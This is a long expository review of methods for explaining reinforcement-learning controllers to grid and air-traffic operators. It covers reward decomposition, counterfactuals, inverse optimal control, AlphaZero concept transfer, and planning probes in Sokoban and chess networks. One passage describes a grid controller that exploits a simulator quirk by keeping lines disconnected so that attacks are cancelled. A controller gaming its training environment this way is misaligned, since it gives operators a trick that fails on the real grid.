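Ten inputs can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so software usually approximates the calculation. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use an approximation that works through a neural network layer by layer. They tested it on a simulated plant with four connected water tanks, where a neural controller sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. The first pump's voltage depended mostly on the error in the second tank, and the second pump's on the error in the first tank. This pattern is plausible because each pump feeds more than one tank, and an engineer who knows the piping could check it.

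In air traffic, scoring whole aircraft is more useful than scoring single numbers. Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, used Shapley values to map which aircraft most influence an AI controller's decisions in a simulator, and showed such maps to 26 participants. Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, trained a neural network on four months of real surveillance data from around Incheon airport in South Korea to predict where aircraft would fly next. When the network predicts one aircraft's path, it computes attention scores that weight the data about the other aircraft. In their example, an aircraft arriving from the west had little weight in the prediction for a second aircraft. Its weight rose after an air traffic controller gave it a shortcut that put it ahead in the landing order. These scores explain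 a traffic forecast rather than an AI controller's decisions, and Chai and colleagues say it is an open question how to interpret them.

### What the controller traded off

Attribution can show that a line's loading mattered, but not whether the controller acted to relieve the line or accepted the loading for the sake of something else. Reward decomposition can. It splits the reward into parts that mean something to people, such as overloads and switching, and estimates the future total of each part separately:

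Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Suppose a grid controller is choosing between two actions:

| Action | Overload | Switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| B | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| A minus B | +4 | −1 | +3 |

The controller picks A, which scores 4 better than the alternative on overloads and 1 worse on switching. An operator who knows that a certain breaker is worn may think the switching penalty should have been larger than 1, and can now identify that penalty as the exact point of disagreement.

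The comparison is hard to take in when it has many parts. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Suppose an action wins by 4 on overloads, 2 on voltage and 0.5 on wasted wind power, and loses by 4.5 on energy losses and 0.5 on switching. The disadvantages add up to 5. The advantage on overloads is too small to outweigh them, but overloads and voltage together add up to 6, so the explanation includes both. It also includes the energy losses, because they alone outweigh the advantage on overloads, so the operator sees three numbers instead of five.

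The parts have to describe the policy that the controller actually follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a small artificial world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. An earlier method trained each part as if all later actions would serve that part alone. The controller got stuck beside the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Examining the parts revealed that its estimate for gold wrongly assumed it would fetch the gold later. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so any action that put off the treasure looked better.

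Their own method finds the action with the highest total and then updates every part on the assumption that the controller will take that action. They prove that the parts converge to the right values if the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof does not cover neural networks, which large systems need, but in the small world a simple network's estimates came very close to the exact values. They also applied the method to a simulated moon landing, with separate parts for fuel, crashing and speed, among others. They designed their displays mainly for experts in reinforcement learning, so the work provides little evidence about operators.

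Reward decomposition splits a controller's value estimates by purpose, so it can't be used with a single-purpose reward, such as the reward for survival alone that worked best for Zetto and colleagues. Engineers could train the controller with a reward that has several parts, though this might reduce performance. They could also split the value by time. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) do this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* by estimating the expected reward at each future step.

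In the earlier example, two switching actions had blackout risks of 10% and 2%. When the safer action's advantage is split by time, it is zero for the first three steps. After that it is 0.08 per step before discounting, because the probability that the grid is still running is 0.98 instead of 0.90. The operator can see that the benefit only begins after a quarter of an hour, and will not expect to see it in the next snapshot.

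Kim and colleagues split the value by both purpose and time, using a simulator run forward from the present state. When the target for one of their tanks changes, its level may at first move in the wrong direction, which would alarm an operator. In the case they examined, the breakdown showed that the controller first reduced the error in the second tank and then reduced both errors together.

These forecasts assume that the controller stays in charge. An operator who plans to take over in ten minutes should not rely on a breakdown that includes an hour of the controller's later actions.

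The two kinds of explanation also work together. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows the parts of the value as bars and adds maps of the inputs that matter most to each bar. A grid operator could use this to see which lines account for the four points on overloads.

### What would have happened otherwise

Operators may also want to know why the controller did not do something else. A counterfactual explanation compares what happened with what would have happened under a different action. Earlier work mostly changed one action at one moment, which is of limited use in a slow process. Kim and colleagues let the user hold an action for a period, ask for a general change in behaviour, or try a different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps between two settings.

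For a more cautious or more aggressive version of the controller, they use

a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁),

where aₜ is the controller's action at time t and a′ₜ is the altered one. If the controller raises a pump from 2 to 4 volts and α is 0.3, the cautious version goes to 2.6 volts, then about 3.0, and so on. Values of α above 1 exaggerate the controller's changes instead.

They also tried the opposite of the controller's behaviour at a moment when the first tank's level was moving the wrong way. This immediately reduced the wrong-way movement in that tank but increased it in the other, and control became worse overall. The result would have been a good answer to an operator who objected to the controller's choice.

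A language model makes these tools easier to use. It translates the user's question into a call to the right tool, writes code for any new controller the user describes, and puts the results into words. On 90 sample questions, the best model chose the right tool about 97% of the time. It is harder to determine whether the final text is true. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations without involving plant operators.

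Their comparisons come from running the simulator forward, so the plant can reach every state they show, provided the simulator is accurate. Counterfactuals that change the state are riskier. One might say, for example, that the controller would have left a substation alone if a certain line had carried less power. Suppose two parallel lines carry 100 megawatts between them, 60 on one and 40 on the other. An explanation that lowers the first to 50 and leaves the second at 40 describes a grid with 10 megawatts missing. The network was never trained on such a state, so we learn little from its response, and no operator could bring the state about.

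Attribution has the same weakness when it changes one input and holds the others fixed. In Mehmeti and colleagues' test, the gradient measures the effect of changing the aircraft's position or its distance to the target separately, but the position determines the distance. Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022), in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning*, take more care when they vary the traffic around an aircraft. They move aircraft only along their assigned routes, changing one coordinate and calculating the other to match. They also exclude changes that would move the aircraft, or others on conflicting routes, past an intersection, because the controller might then have a different set of inputs.

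A state that obeys the laws of physics may still be unreachable. A power station that needs an hour to raise its output cannot do so before an overloaded line trips. A counterfactual meant to help an operator choose should start from the present state and use only the actions and time available.

### What cost the behaviour implies

Reward decomposition requires access to the controller's reward, while inverse optimal control can work from records of what the controller did. Engineers normally write down a cost function and compute the controller that minimises it. Inverse optimal control instead looks for the cost function for which the observed controller would be optimal.

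Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, propose this form of explanation. They argue that standard attribution treats each decision as an isolated calculation, although a controller's actions affect its next inputs. They prefer local explanations because these require analysing only a limited region and are useful for investigating individual failures.

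The simplest case has one number x, the deviation from a target, which changes according to

x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t).

The controller applies u = −kx, so it removes a fraction k of the deviation x at each step. Suppose each step incurs a penalty of qx² + u², where the state weight q is unknown.

If the controller is optimal, the total cost from x onwards has the form Px². Its best action minimises u² + P(x + u)², which gives u = −Px/(1 + P), so k = P/(1 + P). The total cost must also equal the cost of the present step plus the cost of everything after it:

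P = q + k² + P(1 − k)².

Eliminating P leaves

q = k²/(1 − k).

A controller with k = 0.5 halves the deviation at every step. Its implied state cost is 0.5, so it acts as if deviation mattered half as much as control effort. The implied state cost rises to 1 when k is about 0.618, where the two matter equally, and to 8.1 when k = 0.9. The manager of a heated building could use the same kind of ratio to see how much discomfort the controller allows to save energy.

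Only the ratio of the two costs matters, because doubling both leaves the best action unchanged, so the control cost can be set to 1. Some controllers have no exact explanation of this kind. With k = 1.2, for example, the system overshoots its target but still settles, and the formula gives a negative state cost. No sensible cost of this form makes that controller optimal, so any fitted cost would only be an approximation.

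For larger systems, q becomes a table of weights. Porcari and colleagues record how the system and controller behave near one operating point, approximate the system there with linear equations, and search for the weights that best reproduce the recorded behaviour.

They tested the method on model predictive controllers whose cost functions they already knew. These controllers plan a fixed number of steps ahead and minimise a stated cost. The first controlled a linear system with two state variables, weighted 0.3 and 0.1. The method recovered weights of 0.265 and 0.112 when the controller planned ten steps ahead, but 0.014 and 0.041 when it planned only five.

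The second result is partly a success, because the recovered weights reproduced the short-sighted controller's behaviour better than the original weights did. The controller did not look far ahead, so it acted as if deviations hardly mattered and as if the second variable mattered more than the first. An engineer who read only the cost function would have expected the reverse.

The second test was a pendulum held either upright or horizontal. With separate weights on angle and speed, both recovered weights were more than twice as large in the upright position, which fits with a pendulum taking more effort to hold horizontal. But the weights depended heavily on the form of cost Porcari and colleagues allowed. When they added a weight for angle and speed together, the upright weight on angle fell from 63.9 to 11.7 and the fit improved. An operator who saw only one of these numbers could easily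 read too much into it. Neither test involved a learned controller. A neural network may not compute any such cost at all, and the weights summarise its behaviour near one operating point.

### Rules for one situation

Rules can also describe part of a controller's behaviour while the original controller keeps running. Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, use fuzzy rules, which can apply to a degree instead of only fully or not at all. If a rule with an output of 4,000 has a weight of 0.75 and a rule with an output of 0 has a weight of 0.25, the combined output is 3,000. The framework also gives each input a salience value, a score for how strongly it pushes the output up or down.

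The user can ask about a single state, its surroundings, a wider region or all possible states. To explain the surroundings of one state, the software trains a set of rules in three steps:

1. Match the controller's actions near that state.
2. Add examples from the whole range of states, because the system will soon move away from where it started.
3. Let the rules control a simulated system, and reduce the difference between its path and the path under the original controller.

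Yin and colleagues measured the effect of each step on a pendulum mounted on a cart, averaged over 50 starting states:

| Rules trained on | Error in predicted force | Error in the pendulum's angle over time |
|---|---|---|
| All possible states | 102.6 | 0.0228 |
| One neighbourhood, after step 1 | 5.0 | 0.0247 |
| One neighbourhood, after step 2 | 8.2 | 0.0034 |
| One neighbourhood, after step 3 | 2.5 | 0.0012 |

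The finished local rules predicted the force about 40 times more accurately than the rules for all states, which supports the argument that a single decision is easier to explain than a whole policy. After step 1, the local rules already predicted the force about 20 times more accurately than the rules for all states but reproduced the pendulum's motion no better, so matching a controller's decisions around one state is not enough to match the system's motion in closed loop.

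The pendulum was a favourable test, because its controller was itself a fuzzy controller. The errors in the table are also for the full rules, each of which ends in a linear formula. The rules that people read replace that formula with one representative number, so the errors do not measure how accurate the displayed rules are.

A harder test used a small wheeled robot that drives to a target past three obstacles. Its controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on 14 inputs. Yin and colleagues replaced these with five features that people can picture: speed, and the distance and direction of both the target and the nearest obstacle. They then explained how sharply the robot turns, but not which way.

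They compared their salience values with those from three common attribution methods at 100 locations in each of four obstacle layouts. The average correlation between their values and the measured effect of each feature was 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for Shapley values. This advantage is modest, given how much the results varied between locations. The fuzzy rules accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in turning, while the linear formulas of LIME, another of the methods, accounted for 24% to 29%. In one case, the robot's turning depended mostly on the direction of the nearest obstacle and hardly at all on its distance. An engineer might want to investigate that before using the robot near people.

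As in Kim and colleagues' system, a language model chooses the type of explanation and turns the result into a written report. Even small models that could run on modest hardware chose the right scope for 94.5% to 100% of 1,000 generated requests. The study's "user experiments" are simulated and describe how an imagined engineer would work through the explanations.

### One system for operators and certifiers

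Guo and colleagues' 2022 aircraft system is an early attempt to explain the same controller differently to different people. According to Mehmeti and colleagues, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, similarly separates explanations for developers, for people using a system in operation, and for those who govern and maintain it afterwards.

The system runs in BlueSky, an air traffic simulator, with many aircraft on crossing routes. Each aircraft has a copy of the same neural network, which decides every 12 seconds whether the aircraft should speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Guo and colleagues tested their explanations on two such networks and two route layouts, but not with operators or certifiers.

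Operators get a live explanation from a small decision tree distilled from the network. Each test in this tree combines all the inputs with different weights. The display follows the path to the tree's decision, picks the input with the largest weight at each test, and highlights it on a map with a short text. In one example, an aircraft slowed down before an intersection, and the map highlighted its distance to its destination, another aircraft's distance to its destination, and the distance to the nearest aircraft. Only the last is obviously connected to avoiding a collision, so an operator might still wonder why the aircraft slowed down.

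Certifiers have more time, and get maps based on the network itself. To make each map, the software slightly changes the positions and speeds of the aircraft in 1,000 random ways. It then fits a linear formula to the resulting changes in the probability of each action.

In one case with 27 aircraft, the network kept one aircraft at its current speed. The nearest aircraft, just ahead on the same route, had little influence on this decision, while one behind had more. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the aircraft holding its speed was slower than all those around it, so the traffic behind was the greater concern. The maps also showed a sensible pattern in two groups of aircraft on the same route, where a smaller gap behind made speeding up more likely and a smaller gap ahead made slowing down more likely.

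They also looked for a pattern at intersections. In three of four pairs, the aircraft closer to the intersection sped up while the other held its speed or slowed down. In the fourth, both sped up, and the map showed that two more aircraft were strongly influencing one of them. Four pairs are far too few to certify anything, but a certifier could test the pattern in thousands of simulated encounters.

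The operator's display has the weakness Rudin describes, because the network chooses the action but the reasons come from the tree. In most comparisons, Guo and colleagues' trees matched the network's actions more often than ordinary decision trees did. But when the tree's action differs from the network's, the operator sees reasons for an action the controller did not choose. Software could compare the two actions every 12 seconds and hide the explanation when they differ, but it would miss cases where the tree and the network reach the same action for different reasons.

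## The case for teaching people what the controller has learned

An operator who gets a good explanation of every action still depends on the controller to choose the next one. Some researchers would rather have people study a trained controller and use what it has learned in their own decisions.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They distinguish knowledge that people and the program share from knowledge that only one of them has. They argue that most research on interpreting AI searches the program for ideas that people already have, so experts have little to learn from that research. They look instead for ideas that only the program has learned.

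Their best-known example of such an idea comes from Go. In the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised both him and the commentators with move 37. The move shows that a machine can find a strong idea that experts overlook, but it doesn't show whether Go players became stronger by studying such moves.

Teaching operators what the controller has learned could do more than improve their performance. Bainbridge observed that operators of automated plants lose the skills they need to take over when the automation fails. Operators who had learned the controller's methods could still use them after a failure, and could also use them to judge its proposals during normal operation. The teaching would take place away from the control desk, so it would not have to fit into the few minutes before an overloaded line trips. But this knowledge would also fade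 without use, so operators would have to keep practising.

How much people can learn from a controller depends on why it performs well. Schut and colleagues name three possible reasons: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. People cannot learn the first. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller for the 118-bus grid succeeds in large part because it simulates many actions and ranks them with a formula its designers wrote, so a dispatcher who studied it would learn little beyond the formula. People may learn more from a neural network that picks good actions without simulating them.

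### Microscope AI

A proposal from AI safety research goes further and would not let the trained system act at all. Hubinger (2019) describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, as he understood it from Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Developers would train a model to predict, inspect its internals to see what it had learned, and leave the decisions to people or to some other process. Olah calls this microscope AI. He compares it with Google Translate, where a microscope would give users the knowledge of languages stored inside the model instead of translations.

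Engineers might train a neural network to predict line loadings on a power grid, study which early signs it relies on, and teach those signs to dispatchers. The network would never switch anything, so its mistakes could affect the grid only if a person examined what it had learned, found it sensible, and acted on it.

Olah agrees that microscopes are unlikely to compete with systems that act, and is more hopeful about other uses of the same tools, such as checking a model before release. On a grid, microscopes are at a disadvantage because a dispatcher has to recognise the situation and act within minutes. A purely predictive model would also learn from records of what operators did, which would contain little evidence about the effects of switching actions they rarely tried. A controller trained in a simulator may have tried those actions thousands of times.

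Olah also expects networks to become easier to understand as they improve, because weak networks rely on confused versions of the ideas they need. He thinks this trend will stop at around human level, after which the ideas will stay clear-cut but become alien to people. If he is right, the knowledge most worth extracting is also the hardest to understand. AlphaZero is a good test of this because it is far better at chess than any person. Schut and colleagues used it like a microscope, though it isn't one in Olah's strict sense because its developers trained it to win games.

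### How to find an idea that has no name

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) had already shown that many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. McGrath and colleagues could search for these concepts because people had defined them, but Schut and colleagues needed a method for finding concepts that nobody had defined.

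AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, its activations z. A concept vector v is a list of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results gives v·z, a score for how strongly the concept is present in the position. The method assumes that concepts correspond to directions among the activations, and Schut and colleagues point out that it would miss any concept the network stores in another way.

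They found and selected concept vectors in five steps:

1. Collect positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. The difference between them probably reflects something that the program learned late in training.
2. Run the search from each position and record the line of play it chooses, along with lines it rejects. Discard pairs that the search rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.
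3. Find the sparsest vector, meaning the one that uses the fewest activations, that scores the chosen line higher at every step.
4. Keep the concept only if a weaker network can learn it from examples.
5. Keep it only if the activations from AlphaZero's games express it better than those from human games.

The third step is an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T.

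Here zₜ⁺ are the activations at step t of the chosen line, zₜ⁻ are those of the rejected line, and T is the length of the line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small tends to set most entries to zero. A vector of all zeros meets all the conditions as written, so a working version has to rule it out, for example by requiring the chosen line to win by a minimum margin.

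Suppose a layer had only three activations. Subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives 2, −1 and 3 at the first step, and 1, 0.5 and −0.5 at the second. Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line both times, so the vector (1, 0, 0), which gives weight to that activation alone, meets both conditions. The real layers had 16,384 activations, and two lines of play differ in many ways, so a single comparison leaves far too many possible vectors. Schut and colleagues therefore added rejected lines that branch off later, each of which rules out more vectors.

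Some plans are good because they avoid something, such as losing a piece. For these, the inequality is reversed, so the vector must score the chosen line lower.

To decide where in the network to look, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted the independent directions in the activations for each set. Layer 19 had 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. Layer 23, which helps to choose the move, had 6,771 and 6,544. AlphaZero's positions were no more varied than the grandmasters', so the extra directions arose inside the network. They are a reason to search these layers, but an extra direction does not necessarily represent useful knowledge.

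### Filtering the candidates

Most vectors found this way are useless to a student because they represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position. To test a vector, Schut and colleagues collected positions, which they call prototypes, where it separates the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the finished program in less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others.

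Schut and colleagues trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games to test whether copying a stronger player would help as much on any positions. The second student improved much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the first student matched the finished program's moves as often as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of further training by self-play. These results are good evidence that the prototypes have something specific in common, even when no person can say what it is.

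The test for novelty tries to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the human games, and again from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is

(error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions).

A concept passes if its score is positive for every number of directions used in the comparison. It therefore counts as new if it is less well represented in grandmasters' games, so ideas that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could also pass.

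The filter for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the filter for novelty removed 27.1% of those that remained. At those rates, 24 of every 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

One of the surviving concepts appears in a position where a grandmaster chose the natural move, placing a bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time lures the pawn forward and weakens the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but would be lost if the pawn had not advanced.

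Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues think the novelty lies in the combination and in its slow, strategic purpose. They also admit that it isn't clear what this position shares with the concept's other prototypes. To help describe the concept, they drew a graph of how it relates to ideas that already have names. The graph links it to gaining space and to recapturing pieces, but these links only hint at what the concept means.

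### Whether the network uses the concept

A vector can separate good lines from bad ones without playing any part in the network's choice. It might track something that merely accompanies good plans, much as the hour accompanies the evening peak in electricity demand. Concept amplification, a test in the preprint of the AlphaZero study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, checks for this. It strengthens the concept inside the network and observes whether the network's play changes accordingly. In its simplest form, such an intervention replaces the activations z with

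z′ = z + αv,

where α sets the strength. If the network uses the concept, its moves should shift towards those that the concept favours. If nothing changes, the vector may describe good play without being a cause of it. A large α can push the activations far outside the range that occurs in real positions, and the network's response then means little, as with the counterfactual grid that was missing 10 megawatts.

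### Teaching grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, counting the repeats. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

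| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

These counts are from the published article. The 2023 preprint listed the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The article still lists that player's gain as 6 percentage points, which matches the older score. In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it.

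The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of 0.12, which seems too small. With these results and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual calculation cannot give much less than 0.3. The average is then less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven, so the evidence for an improvement is considerably weaker than Schut and colleagues suggest.

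Even a real improvement would not show that the players learned the concepts. The puzzles before and after were different, and although they were allocated at random, the sets were so small that a few easy puzzles could account for much of the gain. The study also had no comparison group for the players, though it compared the student network with a second one trained on random positions. The same design would work for people. If grandmasters who had studied random AlphaZero games improved just as much, the concepts would have added nothing.

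Schut and colleagues say the lesson may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves. They think this is less likely with players this strong, who look for unusual ideas all the time. But the first grandmaster had just seen that all 12 of their answers differed from AlphaZero's, so they had good reason to distrust natural moves in the next 12 puzzles.

The study also counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. This is a sensible standard when the program is so much stronger than the players, but it gives no credit for a different move that is equally good, and it doesn't show whether the players would win more games. The study did not measure how long the players remembered what they had learned, which would matter a great deal for an operator who may need it only once in several years.

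Schut and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, which is fair. The players' comments give it some support. They called some of the ideas new and "not natural", and one of them explained in detail what a quiet queen move was for. But the players succeeded by learning from examples and never received a description of the concept. This limits the method, because there is no description to put in a manual and each new learner would have to work through the puzzles.

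### Plans inside networks that do not search

The AlphaZero method depends on a search that produces chosen and rejected lines. Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning turn observations directly into actions, without searching. It wasn't obvious that such networks contained anything like a plan that people could extract.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found one in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small board but cannot pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of what its moves would do.

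Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the player would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Probes that used the memory were far more accurate than probes given only the board. When they drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first attempt ran into an obstacle. When the network had to wait five moves before acting, the routes became more accurate as it continued to compute.

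They then tested whether the network acts on these routes, using the same kind of intervention as concept amplification. They built puzzles that each had a short and a long route, 200 for the player's path and 200 for a box's path. The network normally takes the short route. They added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

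| Vectors added | Player takes the long route | Box takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, from trained probes | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Layer 2, from trained probes | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Layer 3, from trained probes | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Layer 3, from random probes | 27.8% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size rarely had the same effect in the third layer, so merely disturbing the network does not explain the result. The boxes were harder to redirect than the player, especially in the first layer.

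In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan in a similar Sokoban network without training any probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right. Other channels cover the other directions and the player's path. The researchers identified 59 channels that carry the plan and could not interpret 21.

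When the researchers erased the memory of the 59 channels between moves, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To check that the difference was not due to the number of channels, they erased a random 37 of the 59, and the share still fell by 41.3%. They also found the weights that extend a route by one square at a time. By making these weights 1.4 times as large, they got the network to solve a puzzle on a 40 by 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. An engineer who understands a controller this well can learn from it and also repair or extend it.

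*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. Even without search, Leela's network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

A network can also find a good move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the last stage of Leela's network to its earlier layers, which shows what move the network would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the finished network played another. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and the finished network usually played a quiet move instead. In 97% of cases, the network's estimate of the winning chances was higher after the right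 move than after the one it played.

The look-ahead still worked in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they changed the activations to counteract this, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. Leela normally combines the network with a search, which may correct some of these errors.

A plan found in a controller's middle layers can mislead someone who wants to predict its actions, because the controller may not follow it. But people could still learn from the plan. When Leela's network finds the right move but doesn't play it, for example, a player could learn something from the network that isn't apparent from the moves it plays.

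### From chess to a power grid

Schut and colleagues suggest that their method could form a framework for other systems, but they did not try it on any. Some of what the method needs already exists for power grids. Zetto and colleagues' controller for the 14-substation grid combines a neural network with a search through possible futures, so it could supply the sequences of actions it chose and those it rejected. Operators could then work through examples on a simulator, much as the grandmasters worked through puzzles.

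Comparing chosen and rejected sequences of actions would be less reliable for a grid than for chess, where the rules are exact and both players see the whole board. A grid's future also depends on demand, wind and failures, and the controller receives data on only part of the grid's state. If the chosen sequence had calmer weather than the rejected one, the concept vector might encode the difference in weather. Engineers could avoid this by simulating both sequences under the same forecast and repeating the comparison for many forecasts, but this would require much more computation.

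The novelty filter needs a large record of expert play. Chess has one that covers generations of players on the same board. A grid company would need records of its own dispatchers' decisions, in a form the controller can read. Another company's records would be of limited use because its grid has different lines and substations. Concepts could also go out of date when a company builds a new line.

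Operators may also have less to learn from a grid controller than chess players have from AlphaZero. Chess programs have beaten world champions since the 1990s, so a player who disagrees with AlphaZero is probably wrong. Zetto and colleagues, and Dmitruka and Freivalds, compared their grid controllers only with other programs or with doing nothing, so their results don't show whether a dispatcher should learn from the controllers. In Dmitruka and Freivalds's experiment, a few recurring switches seemed to decide most of the outcomes. An operator could learn those from a short list, without concept vectors.

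A concept could pass every filter and still be false. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller keeps certain lines disconnected because the simulator then cancels some attacks. If a neural controller learned this trick, its chosen lines would consistently differ from the rejected ones. A student network could easily learn the trick because it works in the same simulator. The novelty filter would favour the trick because dispatchers have no reason to use it. An operator who used it on a real grid would give up transmission capacity for nothing. Engineers would have to check each concept against the real grid's physics and operating rules before teaching it.

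## The case for showing plans and consequences in the operator's own terms

An operator can judge a proposed action without knowing how the controller found it. A dispatcher who receives a proposal to split a substation wants to know how the split will affect nearby lines, whether the grid could then survive the loss of another line, and which actions the controller has planned next. Designers who take this position would show these answers, which are all about the grid, and leave out the neural network's attributions and concepts.

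A power line overheats at the same current whether a neural network, a formula or a colleague chose the switching. A display built around such limits therefore still works after engineers retrain or replace the controller, whereas distilled rules and taught concepts may go out of date. The display also lets operators use what only they know. In the earlier example, action A used up a substation that the grid would need for the evening peak. A dispatcher who could see this, and who knew that a large factory was closing early, might still reasonably choose A.

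Bainbridge thought it was unclear what standard an operator should use to judge a computer's decisions. Supporters of showing plans and consequences in the operator's own terms would display a standard on the screen next to the decision.

### Ecological interface design

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design around 1990, mainly for process plants. They were concerned about faults that designers had not foreseen and no procedure covered, so they proposed that displays show the constraints a plant obeys. For example, the water entering a tank must equal the water leaving it plus any change in the amount stored. If the displayed values don't balance, operators can see that water is escaping, even if nobody designed an alarm for that leak.

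Designers find the constraints by drawing up an abstraction hierarchy, which links a system's purposes to its equipment through several levels. Moving up a level explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it works. On a grid, a secure supply depends on routing power within the limits of the lines, which depends on particular substations and breakers.

Researchers at TU Delft have applied the approach to air traffic. An invented example shows what a constraint might look like on a radar screen. An aircraft has to reach a point 60 nautical miles away in exactly 10 minutes, and can fly at most 8 miles a minute. It can therefore cover up to 80 miles, which leaves room for a detour through one extra waypoint W, provided that

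distance(aircraft, W) + distance(W, exit) ≤ 80.

The points that meet this condition fill an ellipse that extends about 26 miles to either side of the direct route at its widest. If the display also blocks out the areas where the aircraft would come too close to others, the remaining space contains every workable detour. An air traffic controller can see whether a proposed waypoint is safely inside that space or close to its edge, whatever algorithm proposed it.

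Berning (2021), in *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, added a path-planning algorithm to an existing TU Delft display for rerouting aircraft. The new display also showed the constraints that guided the algorithm, in increasing detail. One version started with the goal and then added the physical details, while the other started with the details. In a test with ten participants, they understood the algorithm's decisions better, and were more confident that they did, when they saw more detail. Starting with the goal worked better for questions about strategy, and starting with the details was more useful for predicting the algorithm's reasons.

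People understood the algorithm better when they saw more of what guided it, which partly contradicts the idea that a display can leave out the program's workings. But Berning selected that information by its effect on the airspace, and the thesis argues that designers who start from the algorithm risk showing too much. The test used still scenes and measured understanding, so it doesn't show whether people would reroute moving traffic better.

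### Finding the operators' terms

Designers also need to know how operators divide up a system. Rahman, Mishra and Hu (2025), in *Reversing the Lens*, studied this in the logs of a particle accelerator at SLAC, a laboratory in California, with methods used to explain neural networks. The accelerator's operators adjust 27 parameters to make its X-ray pulses as intense as possible. They wrote about 350,000 log entries between 2009 and 2022.

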